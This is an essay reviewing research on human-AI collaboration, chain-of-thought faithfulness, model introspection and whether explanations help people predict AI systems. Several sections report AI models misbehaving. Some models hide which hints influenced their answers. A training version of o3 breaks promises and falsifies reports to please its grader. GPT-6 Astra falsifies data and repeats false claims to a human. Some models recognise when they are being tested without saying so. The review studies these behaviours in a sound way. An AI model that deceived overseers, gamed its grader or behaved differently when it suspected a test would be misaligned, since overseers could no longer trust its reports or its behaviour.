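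More modelling does not always improve collaboration. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) discusses a framework by Wang and Goel in which people and AI agents form representations of each other through interpretation and feedback. The paper argues that collaboration requires support for mutual adaptation, not an AI with a theory of mind, and notes that two-way communication sometimes lowered performance and increased people's mental workload. Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, which concerns the work both partners do together, suggests why this might happen. For example, a robot that asked Ana at every step whether she had understood it would give her more work to do.

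Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues set a more ambitious goal in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024). They want "thought partners" that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the world with them. They argued that language models at the time imitated human behaviour without robustly reasoning about other minds, so they recommended building explicit models of the user and the task. Language models have improved greatly since then, but explicit models still have the advantage that engineers can inspect and edit them.

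Two of their examples show how this works. WatChat answers programmers who ask why a program produced a surprising result. It represents possible misconceptions as small faulty programs, infers which one would have led the programmer to expect something else, and addresses that misconception in its explanation. Miller found that people want contrastive explanations like this, but here the system has to infer the unstated alternative itself. CLIPS helps with tasks such as cooking. If someone asks it to prepare the vegetables while they knead the dough, it estimates how likely that request would be under each possible goal and infers that the two of them are making pizza. It can then choose suitable vegetables without either of them explaining anything.

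CLIPS comes close to meeting Bratman's third condition, because it chooses actions to fit a joint plan. WatChat is better at identifying what someone has misunderstood. But Collins and colleagues warn against interpreting such machines as people interpret each other. A machine need not resemble a person for people to understand it. If it seems more human than it is, users may attribute intentions to it that it doesn't have.

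### Conversation as a way to study a model

Most methods of interpretability treat the model as an object to inspect. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having the model help. In agentic interpretability, a language model takes the initiative in a conversation of several turns, forms a picture of what the user knows, and uses it to help the user form a better picture of the model. They compare it to a teacher, whose success depends on what the student learns. (*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses the same phrase for something quite different, namely making statistical models easier for AI agents to read.)

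One imagined use is teaching people new concepts. Earlier research extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A conversational version of this teaching might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. This could help with the problem Cappelen and Dever raised about concepts people have no word for.

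Kim and colleagues can't directly measure whether someone has a good picture of a model, so they suggest measuring what the person can do with that picture. One test is whether the user can predict a property of an input and the model's output, such as whether the model would judge the output to be a good answer. The user might learn from the model that it rates flowery language highly, then predict its judgements on new examples. Researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual judgements. Another test is whether the user can improve the model. If the model's output identifies a body of code it handles poorly, the user can add documentation to its instructions and see whether its answers get better.

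These tests matter because a model's account of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't explain their own behavior correctly, just as native speakers can use grammatical rules that they can't state. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises another objection, that such a conversation is difficult to reproduce because its result depends on the questions the user happened to ask. Kim and colleagues also recognize this problem, and suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check, and using language models in place of human users during development. The substitution is risky. *Agentic-imodels*, which also used language models as readers, concedes that it is unclear how well this measures what humans would understand.

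The method also needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and recommended other methods for high-stakes uses. But models sometimes hid information in the OpenAI and Apollo Research tests, so users can't assume a model will cooperate. Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

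In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built a more modest system. Users upload a language model and ask questions about it in ordinary language. A second model rephrases each question, software passes it to a suitable inspection tool, and the user receives a visualisation with an explanation. Users can discuss the inspected model without relying on its own account of itself, although the second model could still misdescribe the tool's findings.

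### Whether behaving like a partner is enough

In *Common understanding between humans and machines*, Ivarsson answers both yes and no to whether people and machines can share an understanding. The yes rests on the view that people show their understanding by what they do next. For example, someone enters a hot room and asks whether it is warm, and another person opens a window. The speaker needs no further evidence that the other person understood, and looking inside that person's skull would reveal only a brain. Computers can sometimes respond just as appropriately, so by this standard they can sometimes share an understanding with people, at least until the next misunderstanding.

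The negative answer rests on a view about ordinary language. Nobody credits a recording of an orchestra with musical skill, and perhaps it is just as odd to say that a machine understands. Alan Turing objected that old habits of speech shouldn't decide what machines can do, which seems right. But Ivarsson also makes the practical point, which holds even if Turing is right, that people interpret what someone says partly by deciding who is speaking. An invitation from a police officer means something different from the same invitation from a con artist. People often don't know which category to use for a machine. When a bank's chatbot writes that it wants to find the right loan for a customer, it would help her to know whether it works more like an adviser or a salesman.

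The main objection to calling machines partners is that a system can make all the right moves without any commitment to the joint task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two examples from John Searle that support this objection. In one, people in a park run to a shelter because it starts to rain. Dancers might make the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be acting together. In the other, someone thinks he is helping a driver push a stalled car, but the supposed driver is only stretching his calves before a run. The helper intends that they push the car together but has no partner, and a person working with a chatbot could be in the same position.

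Defenders of machine partners can reply that behaviour is also the only evidence people have about each other. Ana can't see Ben's commitment any more than she can see a robot's. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of an inner state only from machines. But the runner looks like a partner only for a few seconds. If the car starts rolling backwards, someone who was helping will push harder or shout a warning, while the runner will step out of the way. Bratman's conditions suggest other things to look for, such as whether a partner helps without being asked, changes a plan that no longer fits, or tells the other person before giving up.

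People therefore learn little about commitment from a smooth conversation. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, so a chatbot would probably give agreeable and relevant answers even without anything like a shared intention. People can learn more when the task conflicts with something else, such as the user's approval or an easy way to make unfinished work look finished. Researchers can test the same model on thousands of such conflicts, which they could not do with Ben.

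Ana has other reasons to rely on Ben, though. He has carried furniture with her before, he would be embarrassed to walk off, and he could get hurt if the wardrobe fell. A robot might hold on just as reliably, but she would need a different reason to expect it, such as a record of what that model does when someone gives it another job halfway up the stairs.

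## Tests of whether a machine's account of itself is true

Ana can also ask Ben whether he can hold his end of the wardrobe for another minute. Asking is quicker than studying how he has behaved on other staircases, and his answer will usually be good enough. People rely on such answers all the time, even though Nisbett and Wilson showed how wrong people can be about what influenced them. Language models answer questions about themselves just as fluently. Researchers can check a model's answers more thoroughly than Ben's, because they can repeat the question with one detail changed and record the model's internal activity while it answers.

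### The hint test

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is a true record of how the model reached its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

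Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without the hint, and switches to the hinted option on 120 of them. Its reasoning mentions the professor in 30 of those cases. In the other 90, it argues for the hinted option as if it had relied only on the facts in the question. The model's faithfulness rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The remaining 380 questions don't count because the hint didn't change those answers, so there was no influence to disclose.

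In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for another model, DeepSeek-R1. When models learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning usually mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites this work and extends the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints added text to the question:

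| What the added text claimed | Answers that switched | Share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

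The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 switched answers (69.7%). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not consistently higher for larger models.

These figures don't show that models became more truthful within a year. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. That definition greatly affects the scores. For the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A method that first searched for telltale words gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with the judge's 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for C on scientific grounds would pass the word search but might not satisfy the judge.

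People who use these models often see only the final answer, which tells them much less. By a rough count of keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress any mention of the hint, but they may just have been brief, since the instructions only asked them to select an answer. Either way, a refused applicant who got only the final text would not learn about the influence.

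The models mentioned what had influenced them more often than the shoppers in the stocking experiment, none of whom mentioned position, but most people would recognise a professor's opinion as a reason more readily than a place on a table. Young's sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, is closer to the stocking experiment, but it changed only 186 answers out of nearly 6,000. The false claim about an earlier conversation is more like choice blindness, in which people defended choices they had not made. That claim swayed models less often than the other added texts did, but when it did, their reasoning usually left it out.

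Nisbett and Wilson couldn't ask a shopper to choose again with no memory of the first choice. Researchers can restart a model with no memory of its earlier answer, so they can examine individual answers. But Young ran each version only once. On a hard question, almost any extra text might change the answer, so some of the switches may have had little to do with what the hint said.

### Reasoning without planted hints

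Models may reason more openly when nobody is trying to mislead them, so tests with planted hints may not show how they usually reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions and changes its argument to fit. If it answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its arguments can't be what determined its answer. Models that write long chains of thought were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

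Newer models also write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests in which a second model reads the chain of thought and judges what influenced the answer. Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, even Astra's longer reasoning was less informative. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to these questions did cite the opinion more often than its predecessor's, so users who saw only the answers were better informed than before.

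Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may have little to do with its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, it had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something unrelated. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right name.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can mislead. A model may settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it, which the hint test is meant to catch. It may need to write text to compute the answer, even though the text doesn't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting steps and checking whether the answer gets worse. Or it may encode information in its choice of words, in which case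 rewording the text should make its performance worse. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra does this.

As of October 2026, no leading developer had published results for all three. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's own scores suggest that its more powerful models reason more faithfully, while OpenAI reported a decline in some situations. Because the companies measure different things, these reports can't show whose models describe themselves more accurately.

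### Reports about what happens inside

The hint test infers a cause from a changed answer, but researchers can sometimes compare a model's description with the computation itself. Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to work out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

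Schoolbooks teach this method. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, and had learned to add separately, by getting sums right in training. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in a similar way, by applying a general theory of what causes such behaviour. But an adult who says she carried the 1 probably did so for years, with a pencil. Even if she now just remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, she can check her answer with the written method. Claude did use the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found no step in which it carried a 1 and then added the tens. The finding is limited because they traced the paths in a simplified stand-in for the network, though they then checked them by altering activity in the real one.

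Researchers can test a model's account of itself by asking about something they put into the model themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does this by injecting concepts. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, he records a model's internal activity on a text in capital letters and subtracts its activity on the same text in ordinary letters. He then adds this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. He can check the answer because he knows what he injected.

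A test of whether a model notices an injected thought needs control trials without one, since a model that always claimed to notice something would be right on every trial with an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore tells the model that only half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word. The model has to detect the injection and name the concept, which it could rarely do by guessing.

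Models sometimes succeed, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on about a fifth of trials in Lindsey's best setup. It reported the injection before writing anything about capital letters or shouting, so it could not have noticed the theme in its own text. But it also called the thought "overly intense", and Lindsey suspects that such details may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question. One sentence of self-description can therefore be partly accurate and partly made up, and the user can't tell which part is which.

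The closest human case is the patient with disconnected brain hemispheres who said he had got up for a Coke, when the experimenter had also planted the cause. Opus 4.1 did better than this patient on the trials it got right, although, unlike him, it had been warned that someone might plant a thought. Nobody can insert a chosen word into a healthy person's thoughts to see whether they notice. Noticing an artificial disturbance is also very different from knowing why one refused a loan, which involves no such disturbance.

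### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Researchers have tested language models much as Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing people, by checking whether a model's self-report is more accurate than the guess of an observer, in this case another model.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples to train models to describe their own internal features and how parts of the input affected their output. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that outsiders lack.

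*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of it. The researchers collected mistakes and oddities that models produced in ordinary use and edited the prompts to look for the causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that it returned values from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

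The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved a great deal, even on hint tests not included in their training, and did about as well as the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. But when two small models were each trained on data about both, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

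The disagreement may come from what the models had to report. Li and colleagues included questions about internal activity, to which the model itself has the closest access, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked only about visible behaviour. The two studies also used different models, so it is too early to say that either result holds in general. The disagreement may not matter much to someone who has to rely on the explanation. A colleague who has watched a loan officer make a thousand decisions might describe the officer's habits as accurately as the officer could, and has less reason to flatter him.

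To test what reading a model's internals adds, Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate internal activity into words or lists of concepts, and asked it to predict the effect of each edit. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. One tool's output almost always covered both the thing edited and the behaviour, but it identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Chalmers had warned that a list of active concepts doesn't amount to knowing what a system believes, and here it didn't reveal why the system acted either. Changing the prompt and trying again did reveal the cause. A bank could test its model's decision about an applicant this way, but not its loan officer's, because he would remember the case.

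### Whether stated reasons hold in the next case

A model's stated reason for a decision can be useful, even if it is not a perfect account, if the model goes on deciding in the same way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this with 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Each model made a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained it. Then it judged a second case that differed in one or two facts. Five other models tried to predict the second judgement with and without the explanation.

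Predictions are often right even without an explanation, because similar cases tend to get the same answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much the explanation reduced the share of wrong predictions. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the measure is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀). For example, a rise in correct predictions from 80% to 84% cuts wrong ones from 20% to 16%, a reduction of 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, some of them stronger, wrote for the same answers. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged access, although the other models had not been trained on the model they were explaining, unlike those in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

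Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve. The four men died both times, so the principle can't have been the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

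The wider results don't support the conclusion that models hide their prejudices. When models guessed people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. Participants in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment had the same trouble with most of their judgements about the job applicant, but the two studies' measures are too different to show whether people or models did worse.

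This is close to the test that Peters's argument requires, but it does not measure commitment. The models answered the second question without their earlier explanation in the conversation, so a match shows that the explanation described a steady habit, but not that giving the reason helped create one. To test that, researchers would have to keep the explanation in the conversation in some cases and remove it in others. This is one of the few experiments on keeping one's word that would be easier to run on machines than on people, because people can't forget a reason on request.

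### What a model is trying to achieve

A model's motives are harder to check than its reasons for a single answer. Many models learn by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such a model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

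People face the same problem with each other. A careful loan officer may care about his customers or only about his bonus, and colleagues find out which when the two conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while the other learned the opposite. If both copies then wrote code the way they believed the grader liked it, the grader's preferences influenced the model more than the leadership's did.

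The documents always gave two parties opposing preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because models may recognise that as a test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. It did poorly with the version meant to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame this on how that version was trained, and it had started out preferring the grader.

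They then applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training. During that run, the model sided increasingly with the grader on coding style. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents now described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. A task that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar result.

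The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before reading any of the documents, so that belief made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. It kept its word mainly when it expected this to score well. These results don't describe the o3 that the public used, which had also gone through safety training. The invented documents also resembled the test fairly closely, and the results don't show whether the model was pursuing approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

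In some runs the late version wrote in its chain of thought that it would make the promise and then break it. This reasoning was faithful even though the message to the supervisor was a lie. A faithful chain of thought does not guarantee that the model tells people the truth, but it can help a reader catch the lie. This kind of experiment can't really be done on people, because nobody can copy a loan officer, convince one copy that the bank rewards caution and the other that it rewards volume, and compare their decisions.

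### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. When Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, the model expressed this suspicion in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence of whether Astra could be trusted, because the model suspected testing so often and Apollo had so little time to test it.

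OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is real. It had Astra and its predecessor continue more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to other models. Suspicion appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning contained suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than its predecessor. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote its suspicion down, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

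People also behave better when they are observed. A loan officer may be on his best behaviour while an inspector is in the branch, but his colleagues see him on other days too, and he would find it hard to keep up an act for years. A model might treat every conversation as a possible inspection, but researchers can look in its internal activity for signs of this that don't appear in its output. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

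## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a machine

A direct way to test whether people can use explanations of a system is to have them read the explanations and then predict what the system will do next. Computer scientists call a system simulatable if people can predict its outputs for new inputs. Prediction is only one of the four things people can do with a colleague they understand, but it is the easiest to test because each prediction can be compared with the system's actual output.

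### How a prediction test works

Suppose a bank wants to know whether explanations help its staff predict its loan network's decisions. One group studies 16 past applications and the network's decisions. A second group studies the same material with an explanation of each decision. Both groups then predict the network's decisions on 20 new applications, without any explanations. If the first group gets 12 right on average and the second gets 15, the explanations raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Some researchers instead divide the second group's accuracy by the first's, which gives 1.25.

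In another version, people see an application and the decision on it, with or without an explanation, and then predict the decision on an altered application. Mayne and colleagues used this version with models, rather than people, as the predictors.

Both kinds of test can easily overstate how well people understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that an explanation may give away the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to a test case can read off the decision. People may also do well because they know the subject rather than the model. If the network is right about 18 of the 20 applicants, an officer who is a perfect judge of borrowers will predict 18 decisions correctly without knowing anything about the network. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong about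 half of them, and on such a test the officer would predict only 10 of the 20 decisions correctly.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

In an early experiment, people learned more from watching a system than from explanations of it. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked 280 online workers to predict how a program would answer questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question with 100 photographs, the first 50 for training. Workers who were shown the program's answer after each training guess later predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers without this feedback. They could pick up on its habits, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

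Some workers also saw the program's confidence in its top answers, or maps of the parts of the picture and question it weighted most. None of this made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, although the true gain could plausibly be between 2 and 20 points. A method that compared each case with a similar known one raised their accuracy on altered cases by 10 points,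 from 63%. No other result was clear. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so we would expect one to look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The students also always made their first predictions without explanations, so seeing the same cases a second time might have improved their later predictions.

In one of the failures, the model had rated a review calling a film "bittersweet" as positive, and one method gave that single word as the condition for the rating. The researchers then replaced it with "teary" and changed two other words, and the rating became negative. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the new rating. Across all five methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this review were right. Students' ratings of how well an explanation showed the model's reasons did not predict whether they would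 get the altered case right.

Explanations like these might fail because they describe the model inaccurately. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ruled this out by showing half of the participants the model itself, a simple formula for the prices of New York apartments. The other half saw only its predictions. For some participants the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight facts. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

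People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who could see the eight-fact formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula. The eight-fact formula was a complete and true account of the model, and people could have reproduced every prediction with a calculator, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that it gave them too much information to take in. Seeing the formula also made people less likely to correct it when it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, so people may predict a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes.

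*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heat maps on 1,150 people and reported the best results for explanations in these years. A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. One task again used a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After 15 examples, people who had seen one kind of heat map correctly predicted the network's answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. A heat map unrelated to the network didn't help, so the gain did not come just from looking at the pictures more carefully. Some heat maps also helped people predict how a network classified leaves, but none helped with a network that often confused two species of fox.

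Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. People can guess the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights the ears of both foxes, they still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' length, shape or something else. Heat maps that scored higher on a standard measure of faithfulness were no more useful, and perhaps less so. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still leave people unable to work out a rule they can apply to the next case.

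### Predicting language models from what they write

People could learn what to look for, as well as where to look, from an explanation in words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4, which was no longer a leading model by then. A participant might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

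The gain was only one more correct prediction in 50, but Hong and Roth count this as evidence that explanations help. A reader who feels much surer without being much more accurate may be worse off. Epley's volunteers had the same problem when they learned more about a possible liar.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. The explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31. These gains are not strictly comparable with the gain for people, because the models, unlike the people, could apparently decline to guess. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about the many recent studies that use language models in place of human readers, since the same explanations may help people much less.

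Those studies also disagree with each other. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped other models predict them, but Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations by two models without special training did not help any of five readers. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues used decisions based on a few facts and Karvonen and colleagues used odd behaviour. People need more help predicting odd behaviour, because they can often guess ordinary behaviour without an explanation.

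*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that the usefulness of explanations depended on the task. Explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news articles, but were much less useful for predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that this kind of test suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. That seems plausible, since an explanation that the model puts the latest events first describes a pattern that carries over to other articles, whereas an explanation for suggesting one drug may reveal little about the model's knowledge of another.

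Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that some models wrote for users, which averaged 135 words, with the same models' chains of thought, which averaged 722. The shorter explanations were more useful to the model that made the predictions. They may have worked better because the models writing them had to pick out the important facts, as people do when they explain things to each other.

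### Expecting a machine to be good at what people are good at

Most people who use a language model never study explanations of it. They guess what else it can do from what they have seen it get right and wrong, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such cases across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and left their estimate unchanged. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

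This way of guessing works well for people, since someone who can do university physics can nearly always do simple sums. It worked less well for Llama-2, a language model from 2023, which could answer a question about household savings correctly and then get basic arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program trained on the survey to estimate people's expectations, then scored eight models on how well they matched them. If someone gives a model a probability b of being right, the score is b when it is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes.

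GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when α was 1 and worst when α was 99, the setting that suits someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it. The scores at 99 differed very little, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-4 was by far the most capable model and might have been expected to lead. People who saw it do well became too confident about what else it could do.

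Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect machines to find the same problems hard as people do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that more people failed. Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT, but they still relied on it even though it did not predict ChatGPT's failures. This fits the finding of Bonezzi and colleagues that people project themselves onto algorithms less than onto other people.

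People kept making this mistake even with experience. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain black box. Each group had about 60 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that making a machine seem human can make it harder to understand.

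People can also give up on a good machine because it fails in a strange way. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a usually accurate parenting chatbot. Some answers misread the question as a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were just as useless but less related to the question, such as recommending a baby food. After the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more reasonable ones. The stranger mistakes would be alarming from a paediatrician, but they were a poor guide to how often the chatbot was right.

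A current model would get nearly all of these mathematics problems right, so the failures that misled people in 2024 have mostly disappeared. People may still misjudge newer models if those models also fail where a person would not.

### Predicting a person and a machine at the same task

*Human control redressed* (2023), by Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, compared how well people predict a human and a neural network. First, 119 students played a video game about landing a spaceship on the moon. They then watched the first part of recorded landings by a human and by a neural network, and predicted whether each landing would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the human and the network succeeded equally often.

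| Students who knew who was flying | Human pilot | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for successful landings | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| Correct predictions for failed landings | 65.9% | 54.2% |

The gap was similar when students didn't know who was flying, so it came from how the network flew. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and came straight down. The network tended to land outside the pad and slide along the ground onto it. Someone who predicted success every time would have predicted 60% of the landings correctly, slightly more than the students did for the network.

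The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the network. Those who were better at the game thought they were also better at predicting the pilots, but they were not. The students received no explanation of how the network flew, and a sentence about its tendency to slide might have closed much of the gap in accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how well people predict an unfamiliar machine, but does not test how well they could come to understand it.

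### Learning a machine's own concepts

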